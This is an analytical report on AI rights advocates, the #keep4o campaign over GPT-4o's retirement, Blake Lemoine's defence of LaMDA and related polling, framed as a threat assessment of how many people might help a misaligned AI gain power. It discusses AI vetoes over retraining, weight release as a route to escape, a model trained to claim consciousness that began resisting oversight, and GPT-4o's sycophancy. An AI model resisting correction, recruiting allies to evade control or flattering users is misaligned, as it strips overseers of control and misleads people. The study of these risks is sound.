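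A rule against deleting an AI model's weights would still let a company shut the model down, because it could stop running the model and keep the weights on a disk. Someone could, however, steal or restart the stored copy. Some advocates want much more than storage. Will, Mitch and colleagues report in *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI* that Simon Goldstein and the philosopher Harvey Lederman argue that if AIs have welfare, current practices may be killing up to a billion of them a day. Companies retire only a handful of models a year, so a figure that large must count something like individual conversations, which would make closing a chat window a moral question.

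A right to refuse is the demand that would most weaken human control. Correcting a model usually means retraining it, whether or not it agrees, so a rule requiring its consent would let a misaligned AI block its own correction.

Goldstein has also argued, with the law professor Peter Salib, that legal rights for AIs would be good for humans. Will and colleagues summarise the pair's three reasons: rights would bring economic gains, give AIs less cause to "go rogue", and make human promises to AIs credible. An AI that could own property and sue over a broken contract would have something to lose by breaking the law. But it could also lawfully use its own money to pay people to host copies of it or argue its case. Goldstein and other co-authors would also give AIs the vote, with caps on their share of the total vote.

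| Demand | What the AI would gain | Effect on correcting it or shutting it down |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from mistreatment | Rules against abuse, perhaps a way to leave a conversation | Little |
| No erasure of weights | Storage after retirement | Little, but a stored copy can be stolen |
| Consent to retraining or shutdown | A veto | Severe |
| Legal standing | A person who can go to court for it | Delay, which could be serious in an emergency |
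| Property and contracts | Money and enforceable deals | The off switch stays, but the AI can pay for help |
| Full personhood | Most of the above together | Severe, since switching it off might count as killing |

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that almost any right granted to AI would lead to others until humans had lost control. They distinguish natural personhood, which a being has because of what it is, from juristic personhood, which lets a company sign contracts, and they think granting AI either kind would be disastrous. David Veldran, who writes about AI out of concern about suffering, replies in effect that the law could protect AI without giving it full personhood, as it already does for children and animals. Laws against animal cruelty are two centuries old and have not led to animals owning property. The weakness in the analogy is that animals cannot ask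 for more rights, while a capable AI could press for another as soon as it gained one.

### Researchers and campaigners

Two research groups do much of the serious work. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing. It also interviews Claude for Anthropic about the model's preferences, as *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* reports. New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, directed by the philosopher Jeff Sebo, studies animals as well as machines.

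Neither group is full of people who believe that today's AI is conscious. Patrick Butlin of Eleos has examined experts' average estimate of the chance that some AI is already conscious, about 4.5%, and thinks it is roughly right. Robert Long, the group's executive director, says people should be somewhat skeptical of models' reports about themselves. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that when Claude says it regrets losing its memories between conversations, there are reasons to wonder, "Do you really, though?" He also found that Claude seemed to overstate what it wanted. An AI that tried to recruit such people would be talking to listeners who question AI's claims about itself as part of their work.

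Many people who campaign for AI rights also work on AI safety, or want others to. Sebo lists three priorities for the field: detecting consciousness, tracking how attitudes change, and designing rules that address both AI welfare and AI safety. Three senior people at Eleos mentor in MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) proposes provisional legal protections for AI, but lists human disempowerment as well as AI suffering among the main risks from conscious AI. Its leading recommendation is that nobody should deliberately build a conscious AI.

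For people who think this way, the devoted ally's formula gives a negative result. They may care what happens to an AI, but V, the value they put on its success, is far below zero if success means taking control. Concern for AIs is therefore poor evidence that someone would help one gain power. Welfare researchers are also some of the people most likely to notice an AI's manipulation, which is a reason for companies not to treat them as suspects.

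The two concerns can still conflict. The philosopher Anton Skretta argues that any AI capable of the robust deception that safety researchers fear most would also have the capacities that give a being moral standing. If so, the reasons for confining a system and for treating it kindly grow stronger together. Lee Elkin warns that, even if no AI is conscious, an AI granted rights because of public sympathy could hide what it wanted and sway collective decisions against humans.

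The campaign groups are smaller and less guarded. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) recounts how Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) in December 2024 after long conversations with ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o. He called the chatbot Maya and "darling", and it called him "sugar". Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* reports that UFAIR claimed three human and seven AI members in 2025, and that it told *The Guardian* it was formed at the AIs' request. The seven AIs, with names such as Buzz and Aether, were personas of GPT-4o.

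UFAIR does not claim that all AIs are conscious. Maya, which the group calls its "AI Co-Founder", told *The Guardian* that a key goal was to protect "beings like me from deletion, denial and forced obedience", in a passage reproduced in Briefly's *Can AIs suffer?*. Taken literally, protection from forced obedience is a right to refuse. In October 2025 the group warned that technology companies were about to delete several named AIs without ethics review, trial or public consent. UFAIR's *AI Rights Group Issues Global Warning* (2025) quotes Maya as saying that erasing AIs without consent "is not safety". An AI seeking freedom might find friends in such a group, but UFAIR's protest was a press release, which is near the bottom of the ladder of support.

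Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, is a more cautious campaigner. He introduced an index of how well countries are prepared for the possibility of sentient AI. The United Kingdom scored highest, with 49 out of 100. Yet he writes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

The organised field is small. Sebo's centre held a summit in April 2026 that drew around 80 people, some of whom must have come out of interest in animals rather than AI. Lucius Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 experts that spring for *Digital minds governance*, which says the subject "barely exists as a field". Most of the experts preferred quiet work on institutions to public advocacy, partly because people could dismiss advocacy as AI hype.

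### Why surveys find so many more

Opinion polls give a very different impression of the numbers. The Sentience Institute, a US research group, has asked Americans about AI since 2021 in its survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect" and 38% favoured legal rights for them. Among all American adults, 38% would be about 100 million people.

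However, respondents were judging a hypothetical being that most do not think exists. In the next wave, in late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis surveyed 1,099 adults chosen to match the census (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). They found that 17% believed sentient AIs already existed, 45% did not and 38% were unsure. People who favour rights for sentient AI but don't believe any exists would not yet see an AI to help. The survey also gives little sign that the public is eager to free a sentient AI, since 66% wanted a ban on developing one.

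Pauketat and colleagues asked the same questions of 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for studies. This group knew much more about AI (64% had talked with one, against 29% of the first group) but showed less moral concern for it, and only 57% backed the ban. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items, and differences in age, politics or experience with AI did not reliably explain the gap. Estimates of how many Americans would stand up for AIs can therefore depend on how a survey recruits its participants.

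The best comparison of AI researchers' views with the public's comes from Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and to a representative sample of 825 US adults. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed, 25% that one would by 2034, and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%.

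Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 65% among researchers and 67% among the public. The typical respondent's confidence was therefore far below their own threshold in 2024, and the public's typical forecast does not reach it even by 2100.

Respondents then said what an AI should be entitled to if they were confident that it had subjective experience. Both groups tended to agree that it should have respect, legal protection and care like that given to a pet. They were much less supportive of freedom of expression, citizenship and the vote. Among the public, 49% agreed with "computing rights", compared with 35% of researchers. These rights included access to energy and self-development, and would be the most useful to an AI seeking power. Yet 59%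 of the public and 46% of researchers thought that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without it. Strong majorities wanted such AIs held accountable for what they did.

The researchers' answers matter more for security because some researchers are potential insiders. They were no more supportive of AI rights than the public, but they were much less cautious about creating AIs that might deserve those rights. 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build an AI with subjective experience, compared with 41% of the public.

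Opinions may have changed since 2024. Hamid Moradi and collaborators found that around half of 553 academics attributed some degree of consciousness to current language models, though "some degree" is easy to agree to. A 2026 study by the research group Clearer Thinking is better evidence of what people would do. The group asked 403 Americans about 16 concerns over AI, and AI suffering came last by a wide margin.

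That ranking helps explain why survey answers overstate how much people will do. It takes a second to agree that a hypothetical sentient being deserves respect, and disagreeing feels unkind. Respondents also don't have to weigh AI's interests against anything else. A person may sincerely favour legal rights for AI and still put them behind jobs, privacy and other worries when deciding how to spend a Saturday, let alone whether to risk a career.

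### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, did risk his career. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA, a conversational AI that Google had not yet released, would produce hateful or discriminatory language. He talked with it about religion, its rights and its stated fear of being switched off, and came to believe it was a person. Lemoine, an ordained priest, said he reached that conclusion as a priest and only afterwards looked for experiments that might prove it.

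He first went to his employer, Google. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing that LaMDA might be sentient, with transcripts of his conversations with it. He passed on its requests that engineers ask its consent before experimenting on it and that Google regard it as an employee, not property. Managers examined his evidence and rejected it.

Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a congressional committee staff member about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. In June 2022 the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. Before losing access, he wrote to an internal mailing list of about 200 people and asked them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away. *The Washington Post* reported his story on 11 June, and he published an edited transcript himself. Google dismissed him in July.

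Nobody paid Lemoine, and LaMDA could offer him nothing. Within a few months he had gone from private belief to the top two rungs of the ladder, losing his job and breaking his employer's rules. He is the clearest early case of an insider acting for an AI out of conviction. He tried to persuade his managers and then a lawyer, Congress and the press, but nobody has accused him of copying LaMDA's weights or interfering with its safeguards. He evidently thought that humans would do right by LaMDA if they knew the facts. An insider who no longer believed that might have acted in secret.

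Google said at the time that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had drawn such conclusions. One in several hundred is a weak basis for an estimate because it rests on a single case and leaves out any colleagues who quietly agreed with him. LaMDA was also far less capable than today's models.

Google kept developing LaMDA despite his protest and launched its Bard chatbot on a version of it the next year. The protest had more effect on other people. Ackerman (2025) writes in *I've been researching generative AI for years*, "He lost his job, but the story stuck," and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* credits the affair with alerting the public to the possibility of living with sentient AIs.

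### Suleyman's warning and the replies

Three years later Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that there would be many more people like Lemoine. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) argued that developers could use existing methods to build an AI with all the outward signs of consciousness within two or three years. It would need fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, a claim to have experiences, a sense of self, and some freedom to set and pursue its own goals. He saw no evidence that current models were conscious, but he thought that whether an AI seemed conscious would matter more than whether it was.

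He worried that people would believe the illusion strongly enough to campaign for AI rights, "model welfare and even AI citizenship". They would be few at first, but nobody could easily refute them, because nobody can observe another being's consciousness. Society, already divided over identity and rights, would have something else to fight about. He called academic work on model welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". He proposed that companies stop encouraging the idea that their products are conscious and build in moments that break the illusion, perhaps as a legal requirement.

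Suleyman insisted that seemingly conscious AI would arise only if somebody engineered it, and he dismissed the fear of deception emerging by itself as simplistic anthropomorphism. The Lemoine case counts against the first claim, since Google did not want LaMDA to convince anyone that it was conscious. So does the case of the biologist Richard Dawkins. In 2026, after three days of talking with Claude, he declared that it was conscious even if it might not know it, although Anthropic had not set out to persuade him.

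Critics questioned Suleyman's motives as well as his argument. A LessWrong writer, in *Mustafa Suleyman's Seemingly Conscious AI post*, thought "some academics" was an odd description of a field that included Anthropic. Suleyman later wrote a paper with Microsoft colleagues, which says that Microsoft employs all its authors. In *Microsoft AI CEO's "Seemingly Conscious AI Risk"*, Stephen Martin complained that the paper never calls this a conflict of interest, although AI companies would face heavy costs if the law made them respect their models' welfare. MacAskill has similarly argued that the whole industry has strong economic reasons to train models to deny being conscious.

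Training models to deny that they are conscious may also have side effects. The philosopher Sharon Berry argues that a system that values consistency might extend the denial to humans and conclude that their suffering is an illusion too. Training models to claim consciousness looks risky as well. When James Chua and collaborators trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to say that it was conscious, it began to express preferences it had not been trained to express, such as resisting oversight and claiming to deserve moral consideration. An AI that presents itself as a victim may therefore also want less supervision, which would make it riskier to help.

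Naaman and Pasquale go further than Suleyman, arguing that science can never settle whether a machine is conscious, so society should choose not to treat AI as conscious, in order to protect human rights and dignity. Otherwise, they argue, switching an AI off may come to look like murder, and protected machine speech would drown out people's. They regard Elon Musk's defence of Anthropic's abuse ban ("cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok") as a calculated step toward rights that would benefit the machines' owners. Their proposal could settle what courts do, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who already believes that a particular AI is in pain, because that person would hear only that society had decided not to care.

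### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have made that choice. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Tennessee's governor signed a bill in the spring of 2026 that excludes AI from the legal definition of a person, according to *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

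Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed another such bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Missouri's senate approved one in May, but the state's house killed it after industry objected. In September a Kentucky Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, announced one that would also stop people using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

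Lawmakers mostly had human wrongdoers in mind. The Ohio bill aims to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence, according to *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025). Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, also mentioned people trying to marry AI companions, and said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied their definitions from Utah's law, which also covers animals and nature, so many legislators may never have debated AI consciousness. Oklahoma's 94 to 2 vote is therefore better evidence of how little political weight AI rights advocates carry than of what Oklahomans believe.

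Rost accepts the worry about liability but objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or any means of review if the science changes. He suggests a ten-year limit. Caviola and Smith asked 27 experts about the bans, and all of them had concerns. One concern was that the bans could rule out useful trade between humans and AIs, which MacAskill's proposal for credible contracts would need.

Elsewhere, governments are considering giving AIs more legal powers. Hoel and Aguirre note that Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent, and President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed a "non-human corporation" with legal personhood. Neither proposal depends on a belief that AIs can suffer. Politicians who want investment could therefore give AIs the power to own property and sign contracts without any help from AI rights advocates.

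Before the bans began, *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (2021) cited a survey in which just over 6% of professors at leading US law schools counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. But in another survey, of 500 law professors across the English-speaking world, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving sentient AI standing in court. A sympathiser in a state without a ban can still hope to win something from a judge, but a ban would leave someone as convinced as Lemoine was without that lawful option.

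## Counting the users devoted to a particular model

UFAIR claimed only three human members, but by October 2026 nearly 24,000 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, the model behind the group's AI members, available in ChatGPT. People can miss a chatbot without having a theory of consciousness. Attached users, who have a strong emotional or working bond to one model or persona, are easier to count than successionists because they all have a reason to speak up in the same week when a company withdraws the model.

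### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. People could talk to it as well as type, and it could answer aloud and laugh at their jokes. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and many people must therefore have known it simply as ChatGPT.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called this a big surprise. Chats begun with GPT-4o continued with GPT-5. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, and many of them went to an OpenAI question session on Reddit to ask for the old model back. Sam Altman replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", as quoted in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o,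 some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for people paying at least $20 a month. It also promised to retire models on a schedule in future, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*.

On 2 September OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Late that month subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed the replies changing in the middle of emotional conversations, and on 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the switching. Campaigners, who by then gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o, call it secret. That is unfair given the earlier announcement, but partly justified because the screen still showed the name of GPT-4o while another model replied, according to #Keep4o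 Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), a case file they later sent to OpenAI.

In October Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", according to a press release from the #keep4o community (2026). In November the company told developers that it would remove a version of GPT-4o from its API (the paid channel through which other software uses a model) in February. It had still set no date for removing the model from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

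On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models now offered the warmth and the help with creative work that people had missed in August 2025, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention its lawsuits. Families had begun suing the company that same August, and seven suits filed together in November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions in long conversations, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

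Thousands of messages about GPT-4o filled the live chat while Altman gave a podcast interview in early February. Reddit users planned street protests at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). In a press release, campaigners demanded restored access, the release of the model's text-only weights and a signed apology, and threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike". OpenAI retired the model on 13 February as planned. On 28 February, a little over thirty people held a vigil outside the headquarters with placards and several hundred paper cranes. One participant later wrote that they had stated their demands and received nothing.

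Campaigners have continued, asking for less each time. In May they proposed a "Legacy Tier", for which subscribers would pay extra and accept a daily limit on use. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. In October one supporter suggested that OpenAI release the finished model but keep the training data and methods to itself. 量子位 reports no reply from the company to any of these proposals. Three days after that article appeared, OpenAI announced that it would remove the last GPT-4o text versions on its list from the API on 14 January 2027.

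### How many people that was

OpenAI did not say which users it meant by "0.1% of users". Quiroz-Gutierrez applies the percentage to an estimated 100 million people who use ChatGPT daily, which gives about 100,000. Campaigners assume OpenAI counted its whole user base of about 800 million, which would give about 800,000. They object that most of those people used the free version and could not have chosen GPT-4o.

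The objection is fair, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, a figure chosen only for illustration, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Petitioners added that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to select it again. More people probably preferred GPT-4o than the percentage suggests. But choosing a model in a menu shows only a preference, and OpenAI's figure includes both people who liked how GPT-4o formatted emails and people who were in love with it.

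| What people did | How many | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4o on a given day | Roughly 100,000 to 800,000 | January 2026 |
| Signed the main petition | 23,930 | By 11 October 2026 |
| Wrote an original post on X tagged #keep4o | 6,270 accounts | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Signed a petition to release the weights | 472 | By 11 October 2026 |
| Attended the vigil in San Francisco | A little over 30 | 28 February 2026 |

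The numbers fall as the action requires more of people or the demand becomes more specialised. The last row somewhat understates commitment, because the campaign was international and most supporters would have had to fly to attend.

Nearly everyone who has signed the main petition had done so by the week GPT-4o was retired. It had 21,900 signatures a few days after 13 February, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026), and Gizmochina's *Over 22,000 sign petition to save GPT-4o as OpenAI retires popular model* (2026) reported more than 22,000 on 18 February. It gained about 2,000 more in the next eight months, eight or nine a day. Supporters have kept posting but have recruited few new people.

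### What campaigners wrote

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the revolt of August 2025 through the English-language posts on X tagged #keep4o from 6 to 14 August, 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers coded each post by hand. About 27% showed relational attachment, in which the writer treated GPT-4o as a friend or companion. About 13% showed instrumental dependency, mostly among people who had built their work around the model. About 6% showed both, and nearly six in ten fitted none of the ten codes. Lai's codebook lists one-sided emotional bonding under instrumental dependency, so a few of the 13% may have been more attached than dependent.

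Lai also asked why disappointment turned into protest. A program searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice and, separately, for phrases about rights, consent and having a say. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned any loss of choice and in 14.9% of the rest, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts that described the loss explicitly or as coercion, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). Talk of grief and friendship did not follow this pattern. Its ratio for the same explicit posts was 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96), so there may have been no difference.

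The link between complaints about losing a choice and talk of rights could partly reflect overlapping vocabulary. The most striking figure, rights language in 51.6% of posts that used words such as "forced", rests on only 31 posts. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the sample. Lai could not have shown what makes users more likely to join the campaign, because everyone in the sample was already using its hashtag. The campaigners' press release nevertheless cites Lai as showing that a user "whose agency is violated" is twice as likely to join the resistance.

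Wu's study covers eight months instead of nine days. Wu gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, leaving out replies and reposts, and had GPT-4o mini sort them according to a codebook. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to code, about 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count under two reasons. Among the posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style and quality of the replies, 29% users' rights, 28% the lack of an equivalent and 25% some wider public value. Only 11% mentioned personal help or a history of working together.

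Users made a demand in just under half of the codable posts. In 46% of those posts, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. In about 21% they objected to changes in the model's behaviour, such as the routing, and in 20% they wanted more control over which model they used. Hardly anyone asked for compensation.

A smaller category is more useful for counting devoted allies. Wu groups together claims about the rights, welfare or moral status of people and of AIs, and 3,371 posts, about 6% of the codable posts, made such a claim. An unknown share of these concerned the rights of human users, so that figure is an upper limit on the share of posts that asked for something on the AI's own behalf. Another 976 posts, under 2%, called for preserved copies or for ways to run the model independently of OpenAI.

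Wu also found that only 2.3% of codable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model or using GPT-4o through the API. Lai noticed the same scarcity in August and suggests that if people believe their companion exists only inside one company's product, leaving means abandoning it, so they can only complain. Another possible explanation is that anyone who had found a satisfactory replacement would probably have stopped posting under the hashtag.

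These figures are provisional because Wu has not yet checked the coding of topics and demands, which includes the 2.3% and the 6%. So far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. Five AI models and one human coder reached respectable agreement on the main categories, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 to 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Wu's independence is also in some doubt. In their May case file, campaigners reported results from a set of exactly 61,846 posts covering the same months, so they and Wu almost certainly used the same data. The campaigners counted 4,951 posts that gave a trusted relationship as the reason, while Wu counted 8,403 in August under a nearly identical heading. The posts had not changed, so the difference must come from the coding rules. The order of the reasons seems more reliable than any single count.

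### Whether the newer models were colder

Many campaigners said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 conversation scripts written by a clinical psychologist. The scripted users included a lonely retiree, a grieving person and a 17-year-old who self-harms. Keeman and Keeman sent each script's ten messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, ran every conversation five times, and had an AI judge score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

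Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.115). On safety, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and slightly lower at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

The result is suggestive at best. No human rated any of the replies, and the first author's company makes the scoring tool. The scores are so close to the top of the scale that a real difference in warmth might not show. GPT-5-mini is one of the smaller models of its generation, and OpenAI was moving subscribers to GPT-5.2 instead. The scripted users also had no history with any of the models, and a shared history was a large part of what campaigners said they had lost.

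Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments, since its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it never inspired a comparable campaign. They answer that o4-mini was mainly a tool for developers, so few ordinary users talked to it. If that is right, familiarity explains much of the difference between the two models' followings, and GPT-4o may owe some of its following to having been the default for so long.

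### Other AIs that people did not want to lose

In February 2023 Luka, the company that makes the companion app Replika, removed the app's erotic role-play. It brought the feature back the following month for people who had joined before the change. Lai cites a case study in which users experienced the removal as the death of their companion. Keeman and Keeman cite a Harvard Business School study in which about 37% of Replika users called their companion a partner.

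Another companion app, Soulmate, closed later that year. Jaime Banks, whose research Lai draws on, found that users described the closure as a deletion, a departure or a death, depending on what they thought the companion was. Those who saw it as a personality or a body of data tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who saw it as bound to the app grieved.

The closest thing to a campaign for an AI's freedom involved Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney. In February 2023 it declared its love to a *New York Times* reporter and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft cut conversations to a few exchanges, and some users took up the slogan "Free Sydney". The slogan implied that Microsoft was holding the chatbot captive, whereas #keep4o supporters mostly want a company to keep providing a model. Much of it was a joke, however, so the number of people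 who repeated the slogan would be a poor guide to the number who meant it.

The protest over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was less emotional. In May 2025 Google redirected requests for one dated preview of the model to a newer version, and developers complained on the company's forum that a dated version should stay the same. They depended on the model, in Lai's sense, and mostly wanted their software to behave predictably.

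The largest recent loss of this kind was in China, where on 15 July 2026 at least two big chat platforms removed the companions users had built. National rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect that day. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"), 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten people who had lost a companion. Some copied chat logs of over a million characters into programs on their own computers, and others complained about the platforms or sued them. They insisted that they were defending their digital intellectual property and were not emotionally dependent on the companions, but 姜 thinks they were deliberately avoiding the word love.

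The Chinese interviews suggest that Lai's and Wu's percentages, which count stated reasons, may understate devotion. People who say they are in love with a chatbot risk mockery, and Wu counted 3,563 posts that objected to this stigma. Talk of rights and accountability is respectable, so some of the people who argued about users' rights were probably more attached than they let on.

### What the devotion achieved

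The #keep4o supporters have won only once, in August 2025. OpenAI had just taken a familiar product away from hundreds of millions of people without warning, and many of those who objected were ordinary customers who disliked GPT-5 or wanted their old settings back. Restoring GPT-4o for subscribers was cheap. By February most of those customers had moved on, OpenAI had given notice, and the model had become a legal liability. The attached users who remained were louder than before (Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement) but had far less influence. Replika's users did better, perhaps because Luka had little to sell apart from the companions.

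Nearly everything that supporters did falls on the three lowest rungs of the ladder of support. Most posted or signed. A smaller group gave time and money: one volunteer built an archive of more than 1,300 testimonies, others surveyed 645 users and prepared the findings for the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and some paid for API access to rebuild GPT-4o on their own computers. Cancelling a subscription is an odd case because it saves money. Campaigners list their posts, testimonies and survey answers in their May case file but don't give the number of cancellations.

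None of Lai, Wu, 量子位 and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports anyone stealing GPT-4o's weights, leaking OpenAI's documents or sabotaging its systems to save the model. The campaigners' press release and case file promote only lawful steps, such as appeals to regulators and investors. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers who read posts under a public hashtag would not come across a theft, and a company that caught an employee copying files might keep it quiet.

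The campaign seems to have had no open ally inside OpenAI, where one person could have helped it most. A technical staff member who posts as Roon wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it "dies soon". According to the campaigners' press release, another employee advertised a mock funeral for the model on a San Francisco beach on the day of its retirement. 量子位 notes that Prafulla Dhariwal, who leads the team that built GPT-4o, still had the launch announcement pinned to his X profile in October 2026 but had said nothing publicly about the model's removal. An employee who loved GPT-4o would have had good reason to hide it from colleagues like these.

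The demand for open weights deserves more attention than its 472 signatures suggest, because campaigners have repeated it in their press release and through the July coalition. If OpenAI agreed, it could never retire GPT-4o again, since anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy. The danger may be small for this model. The coalition says OpenAI's August 2024 safety report rated GPT-4o low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously, though it omits the medium rating for persuasion. But if supporters persuaded a company to publish the weights of a more capable, misaligned AI, the AI would gain most of what it would from escaping, without anyone breaking the law.

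### Loyal to the AI, the service or the habit

Many campaigners wrote about GPT-4o as a particular individual. One in Lai's sample believed their companion could not survive a change of model, and posted, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." But attachment to a companion and reliance on a tool can overlap. A signer on the Change.org page *4o*, who had begun to write again after a spinal cord injury, calls the model both "my professional writing partner" and "a treasured family member".

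People's requests are better evidence of their loyalties than what they call the model. Supporters of the Legacy Tier are asking as customers to pay more for a product with a visible meter and no updates. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition started by other users in November 2026, opposes OpenAI's plan to end ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December. It describes what they want to keep as "an established interface" and argues for it on grounds of work, education and accessibility.

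Habit also explains much of this devotion. In February the campaigners called GPT-5.1 colder and more "managed" than GPT-4o. Another petition, *Restore legacy GPT-4o and 5.1 access for ChatGPT Plus users*, asks for both models back and counts GPT-5.1 among the models with "human-like capabilities" that gave its organizers a safe space. The two groups may not overlap much, but GPT-5.1 disappointed GPT-4o's admirers when it arrived, and some users missed it after it was withdrawn. This suggests that some users would in time grow attached to whatever model came next.

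The July coalition's fallback request, that OpenAI promise not to delete the weights, is harder to explain in this way, because nobody can talk to a file stored on a company's disk. Some supporters presumably see the promise as insurance in case OpenAI changes its mind. Others may simply care what becomes of the model, and they most resemble devoted allies.

Even the campaigners disregarded what GPT-4o told them. They say that OpenAI instructed the model in its last weeks to present the move to a newer one as positive and safe. They were furious and blamed the company for making it say this. So people can be devoted to an AI and still disregard what it tells them if they believe its real view is different. A misaligned AI could not rely on such followers to obey its instructions. It might not need to instruct them, though, if they were ready to infer a wish for freedom from a model that never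 expressed one.

The GPT-4o users were also hard to fool. They noticed the routing within weeks, although ChatGPT still displayed the name of the model they had chosen. They also rejected successors that OpenAI had made warmer, though it had built none of these to impersonate GPT-4o. People who are loyal to a persona and don't mind which model runs it would be much easier to deceive. Some of Soulmate's users and some of the Chinese users moved their companions to new software themselves, and gave it the chat logs it would need to imitate them.

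## Judging whether AI systems can create devotion

GPT-4o's supporters were ordinary customers before they campaigned for it, and nobody set out to recruit them. If months of conversation can turn a customer into a supporter, a count of devoted people includes only those who have become devoted so far. A chatbot gains a devoted ally only when someone becomes attached to it or convinced by it, and then makes a real sacrifice for it. There is good evidence that many people become attached to chatbots, but very little that attachment leads them to make such sacrifices.

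### A model trained to please

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic AI model as one that pursues people's approval above everything else. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

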